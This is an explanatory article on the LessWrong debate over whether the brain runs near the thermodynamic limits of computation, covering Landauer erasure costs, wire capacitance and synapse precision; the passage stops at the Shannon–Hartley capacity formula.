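# Is the Brain Near the Thermodynamic Limits of Computing? DaemonicSigil's Rebuttal of Jacob Cannell

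## Cannell's case that the brain runs near the physical limit

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Whether a machine could do the same work on much less power depends partly on thermodynamics, because a computer that discards information must release a minimum amount of heat. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a programmer whose main fields are neuroscience, deep learning and graphics chips, argued in a post on the discussion site LessWrong that the brain already works close to the minimum for an ordinary computer. A year later he used this conclusion to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction and had estimated that the brain was about half a million times above the minimum. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell on 24 April 2023 with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

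Readers cared about the number because it might have implications for AI. If hardware can still improve a millionfold beyond the brain, an AI that reaches human level could become much more capable, but Cannell thought it had little room to improve. Two days after DaemonicSigil's reply, another LessWrong user's post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, offered money for an in-depth review of the technical claims. The user was impressed by the analysis but could not tell whether it was correct, and was puzzled that so few people had discussed something that seemed so important if true.

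### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information takes energy. This is because, at the finest level of detail, two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state, so a complete description of the present always determines the past. Resetting a memory cell leaves it holding a 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before, so the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere else. It ends up in the untracked motion of atoms in and around the device, which is heat.

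The minimum heat follows from entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in, given what one knows about it. For W equally likely states, entropy equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting a random bit takes it from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which takes kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. In *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) give the general form, in which a step that takes n equally likely states to m must release kT ln(n/m) of heat, whatever the machine is made of.

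At room temperature, kT, the scale of thermal noise, is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is about 0.018 eV, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum. With 8-bit numbers, it loses about 8 bits and must release about 0.14 eV. Michael Frank, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, derives the limit from the reversibility of physics in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) and cites several laboratory experiments that have confirmed it.

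The energy released as heat when a bit is erased can sometimes be recovered. Condon and colleagues picture a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston that slowly pushes the particle into the bottom half erases the bit and gives off heat, but letting the piston slowly back out recovers all the work. Charles Bennett, a physicist who developed Landauer's ideas, explains in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* that this works for random data, but that erasing known data wastes the energy. Frank adds that a computer's bits are mostly computed from other bits. Once such a bit is lost to the surroundings, its connection to the others is gone and the entropy increase is permanent, so ordinary computing can't recover the energy it must release under Landauer's limit.

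One way around the Landauer limit is to avoid erasing information. Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in steps that each have a unique predecessor, by keeping a record of everything it does. In his original scheme, the memory required could grow in proportion to the number of steps. A computer built on this principle is called reversible. Its designer would also try to save the energy that carries its signals, and Frank's *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* describes mechanisms that would recover and reuse that energy with an efficiency approaching 100%. An operation could then in principle dissipate less energy than the Landauer limit. Conventional computers, including both today's chips and brains, discard the energy of their signals at every step. Engineers have built some reversible devices, but Condon and colleagues judge them not yet ready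 for widespread use, and ordinary computers still release far more heat than Landauer's minimum.

### Yudkowsky's half a million

Yudkowsky's number comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he argued against forecasts that date the arrival of human-level AI by counting the brain's operations. In passing, he said he was confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as powerful as a human one with less computation than the brain uses. One of his reasons was that neurons can perform only about a hundred sequential steps on the timescale of perception, while a chip can perform a billion a second. The other was that biology is "simply not that efficient".

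Yudkowsky contrasted neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the fuel molecule of cells. He wrote that the enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, but that it is over 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger and less efficient. A neuron signals with a spike, a pulse of voltage that travels along its outgoing fibre, the axon, as ions (charged atoms) flow through the membrane. Before the neuron can fire again, pumps have to push thousands of ions back across the membrane along each stretch of axon and dendrite (the branches that receive signals). Yudkowsky concluded that the brain computes "something like half a million" times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at body temperature. He showed no calculation for this figure, which Cannell rounds to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

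### What a dependable bit costs

The estimates that follow come from Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*. He first argues that 0.018 eV is the wrong yardstick. A bit must hold its value until the machine changes it, but thermal noise can flip it. An energy barrier E protects the bit, and the chance that noise carries it over the barrier falls roughly as e^(−E/kT). With a barrier near the Landauer limit, the bit's value is almost random. So in his view, kT ln 2 describes only a switch that is wrong half the time or infinitely slow.

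| Bit energy | Cannell's error probability | e^(−E/kT) at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 eV | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 eV | 10⁻²⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The last row doesn't fit the formula, but correcting it would, if anything, help Cannell's case. A graphics processor (GPU) has about 10¹⁰ transistors switching up to 10⁹ times a second, which gives up to 10¹⁹ chances of an error every second. At Cannell's error probability of 10⁻²⁵, the chip would make one mistake in roughly twelve days. At the formula's 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, it would make more than a hundred a second. Getting down to 10⁻²⁵ takes about 1.5 eV, which raises the energy floor by half.

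Cannell therefore puts the energy of a reliable bit at about 1 eV, and that of an unreliable bit that needs error correction at 0.1 eV. A conventional machine discards this energy whenever the bit changes. On that assumption, the minimum energy for reliable computing is about 55 times the Landauer limit, not counting the energy used by wires.

### Wires

Most of the volume of a brain or a modern chip is wiring. To find the least energy a wire needs, Cannell uses a model from the engineers Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov, who treat a computer as an assembly of the smallest possible tiles. A wire is then a row of tiles, each of which must briefly hold the bit and pass it to the next, using one bit energy to do so. Cannell sets the length of a tile to the quantum wavelength of the electron, about 1 nanometre at 1 eV, and notes that the spacing of atoms in silicon and the size of small molecules are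 on the same scale.

This gives 1 eV per bit per nanometre. In joules that is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which Cannell rounds down to 10⁻¹⁹, and over a millimetre it adds up to about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At 0.1 eV per tile the cost drops to about 10 femtojoules. Real chip wires fall in this range. One of the designs he cites, which Sunghyun Park and colleagues presented in 2013, needs 40.4 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell puts a lot of weight on such agreement, and says that while writing he repeatedly got the right order of magnitude from the tile model before he looked up the measured value. (Critics later went after this model, and the agreement, in particular.)

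Cannell's estimate for the brain depends on the total length of its wiring and the traffic on it. At an average of 10 bits a second, his result of about 1 watt implies about 10⁹ metres (a million kilometres) of axon and dendrite, since 10¹⁸ nanometres times 10 bits a second times 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre is 1 watt. With less reliable signals, the result would be 0.1 watts.

He also compares this with an estimate of the energy axons use. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps, called the nodes of Ranvier, and the spike jumps from one gap to the next. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, had estimated that a one-millimetre jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is 0.03 eV per nanometre, which is not quite twice the Landauer limit and below the low end of Cannell's own range. Cannell considers the two estimates to agree within roughly an order of magnitude.

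Cannell also uses wiring to explain why a chip with as much raw computing power as a brain uses so much more energy when it runs a network of that size. The network's connection strengths take up about 10¹⁵ bits. In a GPU they sit in memory chips about 3 centimetres from the processor, and fetching them all once takes 3,000 joules at the per-tile energy. Doing so a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain keeps each connection strength in the synapse that uses it and sends only neurons' outputs over long distances, which cuts the traffic about ten-thousandfold.

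Cannell also uses the GPU as an indirect check. Suppose half of its 10¹⁰ transistors switch on each cycle, a billion times a second, at 1 eV each. The chip would then use a little under 1 watt, whereas Cannell puts the actual figure at about 100. If every switch also has to drive about ten tiles of wire, the minimum rises to about 10 watts, only one order of magnitude below what the GPU uses. Cannell estimates that a GPU performs about as many operations per second as a brain but uses some 30 times the power, which would leave the brain little room to improve.

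### Synapses

A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. When a spike arrives, the synapse passes on a current whose size depends on the strength of the connection. Cannell treats this as a multiplication, followed by an addition when the receiving neuron sums its inputs. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each handles a spike about once every two seconds, so the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. If each counts as up to ten simple operations, the total is up to 10¹⁵ a second.

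These multiplications are analog. The answer is a quantity of charge, made up of many separate carriers (electrons in a chip, ions in a synapse), and each carrier has some chance of going the wrong way. Precision therefore has to come from numbers. With N carriers the signal can take about N different values, worth log₂ N bits, but the random errors blur neighbouring values together and that uncertainty has to come off:

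bits ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe · N · α(1 − α))

Here α is the probability that a single carrier is in error. The brain works at about 70 millivolts, which gives each carrier 0.07 eV and an α of about 0.06. At that value, 2πe · α(1 − α) is very close to 1, so the formula reduces to about ½ log₂ N. Eight bits of precision then require 2¹⁶, or 65,536, carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per carrier, one multiplication uses around 10,000 eV, over half a million times the Landauer limit. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to 0.16 to 1.6 watts, though Cannell gives 0.1 to 1.

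Cannell's choice of eight bits matters because each extra bit quadruples the number of carriers needed. He defends it on the grounds that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and that eight bits is near the precision at which a digital multiplier starts to beat an analog one. Measurements in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, put the average synapse nearer to 5 bits, which would reduce the carriers needed by a factor of 64. He replies that synapses vary widely and the few precise ones use most of the energy, so average energy use falls much less than that of a typical synapse. He also finds it a telling coincidence that neuroscientists estimate about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane when a synapse fires.

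### The total, and what it is a limit on

Wires and synapses together need an estimated 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell gives the brain a budget of 10 watts, and Yudkowsky's essay gives it 20. The brain therefore uses 5 to 10 times the minimum if that minimum is 2 watts, and 50 to 100 times if it is 0.2 watts, which is still far below half a million. Cannell's summary, that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit "given its size", relies on the 2-watt estimate.

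Cannell includes the qualifier "given its size" because a smaller brain would have shorter wires. He allows that the brain is a few orders of magnitude from the best that a machine of any size could do. He argues that the brain can't shrink partly because of heat. A brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would have to shed a hundred times as much heat through each square centimetre of surface.

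Cannell explains the brain's slowness in a similar way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. If each operation already uses nearly the minimum possible energy, power rises in proportion to speed. By his figures, a machine equivalent to the brain that used 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would need 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

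Cannell says several times in the 2022 post that his argument covers only one class of machine, "non-exotic, irreversible computers". He concludes that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be", given its power, its cooling and the amount of experience it learns from. The claim excludes reversible computers and wires that carry signals without loss, such as superconductors. He mentions optical and superconducting links but considers them impractical for the short, dense wiring that makes up most of a chip or a brain.

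*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the 2023 post, is much more combative, and the qualifier is harder to find. Cannell lists "brain inefficiency" first among the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's forecast. He then quotes Yudkowsky's passage about ATP synthase and calls him "completely out of his depth", saying he doesn't understand how the Landauer limit works, how much energy analog synapses must use or what wiring requires. Biology, Cannell says, is "incredibly thermodynamically efficient". He also argues that if brains really used a million times more energy than necessary, chips should have overtaken them long before the manufacturer TSMC approached the limits of miniaturisation, yet brains still use less energy than computers for comparable work.

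Some readers defended Yudkowsky by saying that he might have had reversible computers in mind. Cannell replies, also in the 2023 post, that the essay never mentions them. He also points out that Yudkowsky traces the waste to pumping ions along axons and dendrites, which he considers irrelevant to a comparison with a superconducting or optical machine. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that biology does badly even with the materials it has. Cannell adds that if Yudkowsky agreed that brains are efficient for conventional computers, he would substantially weaken his own larger argument, and that Yudkowsky "is not the kind of writer who weakens his own arguments".

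## DaemonicSigil's rebuttal and the cost of erasing a bit reliably

In the short post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputes only Cannell's energy minimum and doesn't address his forecasts about AI. Cannell based that minimum on the energy needed to keep bits reliable, multiply with analog signals and send bits down wires. DaemonicSigil argues that existing machines need this energy because of how they work, and that thermodynamics doesn't require a machine to work that way.

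DaemonicSigil points out that the error probability formula in the Michael Frank paper Cannell cited comes from a section where Frank temporarily assumes that a computer loses the whole bit energy when it erases a bit. In the next section, Frank explains that the computer could recover part of that energy. DaemonicSigil concludes that erasing a bit has to release only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is. Analog signals aren't necessary either, because a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase 16 bits, and moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it.

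DaemonicSigil also objects to Cannell's use of the word "thermodynamics". The laws of thermodynamics have survived several revolutions in physics, so people who know some physics treat a claim based on them as almost proved. But part of Cannell's case, that superconducting wires are impractical, is a judgement about engineering. DaemonicSigil calls this a motte and bailey, an argument that switches between a bold claim and one that is easier to defend. Even if nobody could ever build anything more efficient than a brain, the reason would be that engineering limits are much tighter than thermodynamic ones, so a headline about thermodynamics would still be "misleading at best".

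### Which machines the limit covers

Cannell replied in the comments that he had only ever meant conventional computers. He had said so in 2022 and found it tedious to repeat the caveat every time he used the word "computer". Another commenter answered that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" had become Cannell's shorthand for a weaker claim, that the brain is near the limit unless someone makes progress on reversible computing. Cannell agreed that this was fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation".

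He did not accept that the qualifier weakened his case against Yudkowsky. He compared himself to someone calculating that an upcoming nuclear test won't set the atmosphere on fire, who doesn't have to show that no future technology ever could. He repeated his view that Yudkowsky's figure was about conventional machines. If it depended on reversible ones, he added, an AI could not easily gain a factor of a million from better hardware any time soon.

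To support this, Cannell calculated that a machine a million times more efficient than the brain would have to perform about 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second on 10⁻⁵ watts. That is 0.06 eV per operation, enough to erase three or four bits at the Landauer limit. Cannell considered such a machine impossible without fully reversible computing.

The same kind of arithmetic makes Yudkowsky's number look reasonable, though, if he meant what thermodynamics allows. That is the plain reading of his words, which don't limit the claim to conventional computers. At DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV per multiplication, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would take between 5 and 50 millionths of a watt. A brain running on 10 to 20 watts uses 200,000 to 4 million times as much. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls inside that range, but he may have been lucky.

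Much of the quarrel was therefore about wording, but the two disagreed about the physics of erasing bits. DaemonicSigil agreed that current technology needs about 1 eV per bit, and Cannell agreed that a future reversible computer could beat the brain. DaemonicSigil then asked whether they also agreed that such a machine could erase bits using kT ln 2 of energy each. Cannell said that it could do so only with "near infinite time" and an error probability of 50%, which would make the erasure useless.

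### Why a high barrier need not cost much

Suppose a particle can sit in either of two wells, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1. A wall 50 kT high separates them, so thermal noise almost never carries the particle across. Landauer analysed a way of resetting such a bit to 0 by leaving the wall in place and lifting the right well until a particle there spills over. This takes nearly 50 kT if the particle is on the right and nothing if it is on the left, or about 25 kT on average. A particle that spills over drops into the left well, and the energy turns into heat.

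DaemonicSigil's main point is that a machine needs the wall only while it cares about the bit's value. Once it has decided to erase the bit, it can lower the wall first. The particle is almost never on top of the wall, so lowering it costs almost nothing, and afterwards the particle wanders freely between the two sides. The machine then slowly lifts the right-hand side. When that side is at height E, the particle is there with probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)), and lifting it a little further takes energy only if the particle is there. The average work is the sum of all these small steps:

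∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2

The machine uses more than half of this energy over the first kT of height, and 99% over the first 5 kT. By then the particle is on the right less than 1% of the time. Lifting further makes the erasure more reliable and adds almost nothing to the average work. At 35 kT, the chance of finding the particle on the wrong side is below 10⁻¹⁵. The machine then puts the wall back and lowers the right-hand side, which is empty.

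### The simulation

The integral assumes that the machine lifts the state infinitely slowly. To find out what happens at a finite speed, DaemonicSigil wrote a simulation and published it in a follow-up post. The model has a handful of states, some of them connected, and a single particle that thermal noise knocks from one to another. The particle jumps to a connected state of equal or lower energy at a rate of 1/τ, and to one that is higher by ΔE at a rate of e^(−ΔE/kT)/τ. The constant τ is therefore the typical time noise takes to move the particle when nothing stands in its way. The machine controls the energy Eᵢ of each state, and pays for raising a state in proportion to the probability pᵢ that the particle is in it:

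average energy cost = ∫ Σᵢ pᵢ (dEᵢ/dt) dt

DaemonicSigil set the error probability at 10⁻¹⁵. With two states and no wall, erasing a bit took 0.79 kT of energy and 139 τ of time. With Landauer's double well, where the wall stays up, it took about 20 kT.

The low-energy way to erase a well-protected bit uses four states in a row. The outer two hold the bit, and the inner two start out very high and serve as the wall. The machine lowers the inner states and raises the outer ones, which moves the particle inwards. It gains energy from lowering the inner states and uses it to raise the outer ones, with a small loss. (Moving a particle from one state to another in this way, with no erasure, used 0.15 kT in a separate run.) The particle's two possible positions are now side by side with no wall between them, and the machine erases the bit as in the two-state case. The whole procedure used 0.81 kT,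 17% more than the Landauer limit, and took about 1,200 τ.

The time seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the reliability, so an error probability of 10⁻²⁵ might take less than twice as long. DaemonicSigil admits that a hundredfold slowdown would be terrible for a processor, and proposes a reversible processor that passes its unwanted bits to a separate "radiator", where a hundred times as many erasing units can make up for their slowness. This answers the question about physics, but it relies on a kind of machine that Cannell had excluded from the start to achieve low-energy erasure.

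### Cannell's objections

Cannell argued in the comments that the procedure couldn't work. He first objected that DaemonicSigil had calculated an average over many bits, whereas a logic circuit needs to erase one particular bit with near certainty. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy was an average. Some erasures use more energy and others less, but each has only a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of failing. DaemonicSigil is right, and the Landauer limit also applies to average energy.

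Cannell also said that a machine can't "magically" raise and lower a wall. The wall consists of other particles, which must sit in stable wells of their own, so in his view moving it means moving another bit, which takes another 40 kT. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit's value, so its motion carries no information and leaves nothing extra to erase. Otherwise, Landauer's own procedure would have the same problem, since it also has to lift a well. DaemonicSigil's example was a flywheel with electric charges fixed around its rim. As the wheel turns, the charges pass the particle and raise and lower the energies of its states.

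Cannell thought the flywheel was useful only for signals passing along a wire. A memory has to hold a bit for as long as necessary and erase it on demand. DaemonicSigil suggested keeping the particle in states out of the wheel's reach until a control signal moves it into states nearby. Cannell objected that steering the particle reliably would take about 1 eV. DaemonicSigil replied that 1 eV is the energy difference between the states the particle occupies and those it must stay out of, and that a machine doesn't lose energy just because such a difference exists. Cannell pointed out that his version of the device takes in two bits and puts out one, so it can't be reversible. That is true, but losing one bit accounts for only kT ln 2 of heat, not 1 eV. They never agreed, and Cannell didn't identify a step that would have to release the rest of the 1 eV.

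Cannell quoted Frank, who had written that any reliable irreversible device must dissipate about 40 kT per bit operation at room temperature, "full stop, end of story". Frank later joined the thread and explained that he had meant conventional designs, which erase bits by throwing away the signal energy. He said more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take more time, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial. He wanted to see a detailed analysis of a concrete device, and thought reversible computing a more interesting goal because it avoids most erasures altogether. DaemonicSigil replied that the post had only asked whether the laws of physics rule out low-energy erasure.

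### Measured erasures and the price of speed

Physicists had already published several experiments that reliably erased a bit using much less than 40 kT when Cannell told DaemonicSigil that such a result would be worth publishing. The first experimental test of Landauer's principle, in 2012, used a microscopic particle that a laser held in a double well. Other groups have since used electrical circuits and nanomagnets.

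Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, describe a memory made from a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam that bends to one side for 0 and to the other for 1. The energy wall between the two positions is 12.5 kT high, or 18 times the Landauer limit. Their basic procedure merges the two energy wells, then shifts the beam to the side they want. When this takes about a fifth of a second, the work is within 1% of kT ln 2 and fewer than one erasure in a thousand fails, so the energy of the wall is clearly not lost. But a failure rate of one in a thousand is far higher than 10⁻¹⁵, so the evidence for very reliable bits is still theoretical.

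Erasing a bit faster takes more energy. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer, 2020) summarises experiments and theory which suggest that the minimum energy is kT ln 2 plus a term inversely proportional to the time taken. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives the same rule for classical bits. For the cantilever's basic procedure, the extra term is about 4.2 kT divided by the number of times the beam could have swung back and forth during the erasure, so an erasure that lasts ten swings takes about 1.1 kT in total. Some quantum systems may be exceptions, according to *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024).

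Cannell's claim was that reliability itself is expensive, and Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, address this for very fast erasure. They model a particle that moves against strong friction, and a machine that can only tilt the energy landscape or change its curvature. The minimum work is approximately

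W ≈ m q² / [μ t (m + q²)]

where t is the time taken and μ measures how easily the particle moves. The quantity m is the particle's average squared distance from the middle at the start, and q is how far out on the wrong side the machine has to reach to achieve the success rate it wants. As the success rate approaches 100%, q grows without limit, but the work levels off at m/(μt). In this regime speed is expensive, and near-perfect reliability adds only a limited amount.

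Other papers disagree about erasure with exactly zero error. *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing* (2018) concludes that it is possible in finite time and at finite cost, while *Time-cost-error trade-off relation in thermodynamics* (2024) concludes that it requires infinite time and infinite cost. A computer doesn't need zero error, so neither result supports the claim that erasure near kT ln 2 must fail half the time.

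Frank's point about control mechanisms is harder to dismiss. Machta (2015), in *A dissipation bound for thermodynamic control*, considers a machine whose controls are physical objects that thermal noise can push backwards as well as forwards. To keep them moving forwards on average, the machine has to dissipate a minimum amount of energy, however slowly it runs. Experiments don't show this because they leave out the energy that drives the controls, such as the "relatively enormous" dissipation of a laser. This gives some support to Cannell's suspicion that moving a wall always dissipates some energy. But the minimum grows only with the square root of the size of the system, so a single mechanism that drove a million identical bits together would need to dissipate only a thousand times as much as one that drove a single bit. The argument therefore gives no support for a fixed minimum of 40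 kT per bit.

### Erasure in conventional computers

The best support for Cannell's number is a result that neither side mentioned. In *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues study machines whose control signals look the same when played backwards, as the regular clock pulses of today's computers do. They find that erasing a random bit on such machines with error probability ε takes at least ½ kT ln(1/ε) of energy, so the minimum rises with reliability.

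This is because the energy a process must dissipate depends on how much more likely a change is than the reverse change would be with the control signals run backwards. If the signals are symmetric, running them backwards makes no difference. They turn a 1 into a 0 almost every time, and a 0 into a 1 with probability ε, so the ratio is about 1/ε and the dissipation is kT ln(1/ε). Only half of random bits start as a 1, which accounts for the factor of ½.

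Landauer's procedure of tilting the wells and then tilting them back is symmetric in this way. At an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the formula gives 17 kT, close to the 20 kT that DaemonicSigil found for the double well. At Cannell's 10⁻²⁵, it gives 29 kT, or 0.74 eV, which is about 40 times the Landauer limit. Cannell's factor of about 50 is therefore roughly right for a conventional computer with symmetric clock signals.

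A machine can avoid this extra dissipation by using a sequence that differs when run backwards: it lowers the wall before tilting the wells, then raises the wall before removing the tilt. The cantilever's slow erasures dissipate about 0.7 kT, whereas the symmetric formula gives at least 3.5 kT for the same failure rate. Wimsatt and colleagues caution that this helps only if producing asymmetric signals takes no energy, and in today's computers it does take energy.

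Ordinary transistors might still be able to erase bits using less energy than they do now. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (Basile and Proesmans, 2024) modelled the six-transistor memory cell that processors use for their fastest storage, and searched for the control voltages that would waste the least energy. With an error rate of 0.5%, the fastest erasures dissipated about 5 kT. Slower ones dissipated more, because the cell constantly uses power to hold its bit. Lowering the supply voltage reduced the dissipation further, but exponentially shortened how long the cell could hold a bit.

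## Whether wires and synapses must use as much energy as they do

Cannell attributes up to 1 watt of the brain's minimum power to its wires and up to 1 watt to its synapses. He might still be right about the total even if a machine could erase bits using little more than kT ln 2 of energy per bit, provided that signals always lose energy as they travel and that a synapse can't multiply without thousands of charge carriers.

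DaemonicSigil argues that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy per nanometre for sending a bit along a wire, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a hard drive full of data drifting through space. The drive carries the data any distance without using energy, and whoever set it moving can recover the energy they put in by slowing it down at the end.

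Cannell accepted this for light and for superconducting wires but considered both impractical inside a chip. A photon with 1 eV of energy has a wavelength of about a micrometre, a thousand times the length of one of his tiles. DaemonicSigil conceded that light was impractical but saw no reason to dismiss superconductors, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell and his critics argued for weeks about the remaining case, ordinary wires.

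### Is a wire a row of bits?

Cannell defended the tile model in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Suppose a wire needs 1 eV to deliver a reliable bit. The first half of the wire is also a wire, delivering a bit to the second half, so the two halves together need 2 eV. Four quarters need 4 eV, and so on down to pieces about as long as an electron's wavelength. Each piece copies the bit from its neighbour and erases whatever it held before. A piece could pass the bit on without erasing anything, but it would also pass on any noise, which would build up along the wire until the signal was lost.

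Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, replied that neighbouring pieces of a wire don't hold separate bits. In his example, a transistor raises the voltage of a 100-micrometre wire over 0.1 nanoseconds. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere at once. Copying a bit has to dissipate energy because two cells that could be in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) end up in one of two (00 or 11). Neighbouring nanometres of copper were never at different voltages, so no information is erased. Byrnes added that, by Cannell's reasoning, a memory chip would have to use energy separately for each of the billions of atoms in the plate that stores a single bit.

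Cannell answered that a wire holds many different bits along its length. That can be true of a long cable, but on a chip wire that carries a billion bits a second, each bit would stretch over about 15 centimetres, far more than the length of the wire. Cannell later wrote that chip wires "do charge/discharge the entire wire to send a bit", which is hard to reconcile with treating a wire as a row of tiles that each hold a separate bit.

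The engineers who devised the tile model seem to have meant something narrower by it. A commenter on Byrnes's later post found that their papers describe a processor with the smallest possible switches packed as tightly as possible. Each switch has to copy its output to about four others, and the engineers calculated how many electrons that takes. They got roughly one switching energy per tile of wire and used that as a convenient approximation. For long wires, they used the standard formula for charging a capacitor.

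### Why chip wires use what they do

Byrnes uses the same formula in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A wire and the metal around it form an unwanted capacitor, which charges when the voltage rises and discharges when it falls. This charging and discharging loses about ½CV² of energy per bit on average, where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage.

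Chip wires run at about 500 millivolts (mV) because transistors need it. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and each electron carries only one unit of charge, so it takes about 500 mV to raise the barrier to 20 kT. The wire itself could manage with far less. Byrnes estimates its thermal noise from the standard formula and finds that 0.7 mV would be 20 times larger. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, running the wire at 500 mV uses about 500,000 times more than necessary. (That this is also Yudkowsky's number is an accident.)

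To save that energy, engineers would need either tiny converters that step up the voltage in front of each transistor, or a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes, who learned this approach from the Berkeley professor Eli Yablonovitch, lists several candidates. One is a mechanical switch that carries hundreds of electron charges, so that a small voltage moves it reliably. Another is a pair of piezoelectric blocks that turn a small voltage into a squeeze and the squeeze into a larger voltage. A group at IBM worked on that idea and seems to have abandoned it. Byrnes thinks at least some of the candidates are physically sound but doesn't particularly expect any of them to reach commercial chips. Cannell predicted that they would fail, or succeed only by being reversible.

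The capacitor formula also explains the agreement with real chips that had impressed Cannell. Byrnes assumes a capacitance of about 10ε₀ per metre of wire, where ε₀ is the constant 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. ½CV² is then about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 500 mV and 44 at 1 volt, both within the range of 10 to 100 that Cannell's tiles give. Byrnes first used a capacitance ten times smaller, but raised it after a reader pointed to measurements of Intel's chips, the lowest of which was about 15ε₀.

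Cannell had considered a similar match before and drawn the opposite conclusion. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, someone estimated the capacitance of a chip wire at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. Cannell divided one electron charge by one volt and by the electron's wavelength at that voltage, 1.23 nanometres, and got the same number. He put the probability of a coincidence at "essentially epsilon". But the match depends on choosing one volt. At 0.1 volts, Cannell's calculation gives three times as much capacitance, although a wire's capacitance doesn't change with voltage. The energy estimates differ even more at 0.1 volts, where the tile model still gives 10 femtojoules per millimetre and Byrnes's formula gives 0.4.

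In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell said he regretted using the word "fundamental". He now described a trade-off between size and energy, in which larger wires or larger carriers of information can use much less than 1 eV per nanometre. He still thought it telling that evolution and human engineers had arrived at similar energies with such different materials. The thinnest axons use about 1 eV per bit per nanometre, and those with insulating sheaths are closer in energy use to the best copper wires.

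But an axon is also a capacitor. With textbook values for a thin axon (0.3 micrometres across, a membrane capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre and a spike of 100 mV), the energy to charge it, ½CV², is about 50 femtojoules per millimetre, or 0.3 eV per nanometre. So axons and chips could be similar because both charge a capacitor to the voltage their switches need, without any deeper limit. This doesn't make either kind of wire easy to improve.

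### The coaxial cable

Cannell had told Byrnes that he would change his mind if a conventional wire at room temperature measurably used less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 2 femtojoules per millimetre. Byrnes had already described an imaginary thin wire inside a grounded tube, with a vacuum between them. The sender would raise or lower the wire's voltage by 10 mV, using 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell objected that a reliable bit needs 1 eV however it is sent, which means about 100 electrons at 10 mV. But a millimetre of Byrnes's wire would hold the charge of about 1,500 electrons and 7.5 eV of energy. It falls short of Cannell's requirement only if every nanometre needs its own 1 eV, which is the point in dispute.

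Ege Erdil, another commenter, found the tile model strange but doubted that anyone could beat its numbers by much, and suggested checking a long cable. The pseudonymous commenter spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, did so with the data sheet of a rigid coaxial cable. If 1 watt enters 100 metres of this cable at 5 gigahertz, about 94 milliwatts come out at the other end and the cable turns the other 906 into heat. (The quoted loss of 10.9 decibels would actually leave 81 milliwatts, which hardly affects the result.) The most information the cable can carry follows from a theorem of Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley:

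capacity = B log₂(1 + S/N)

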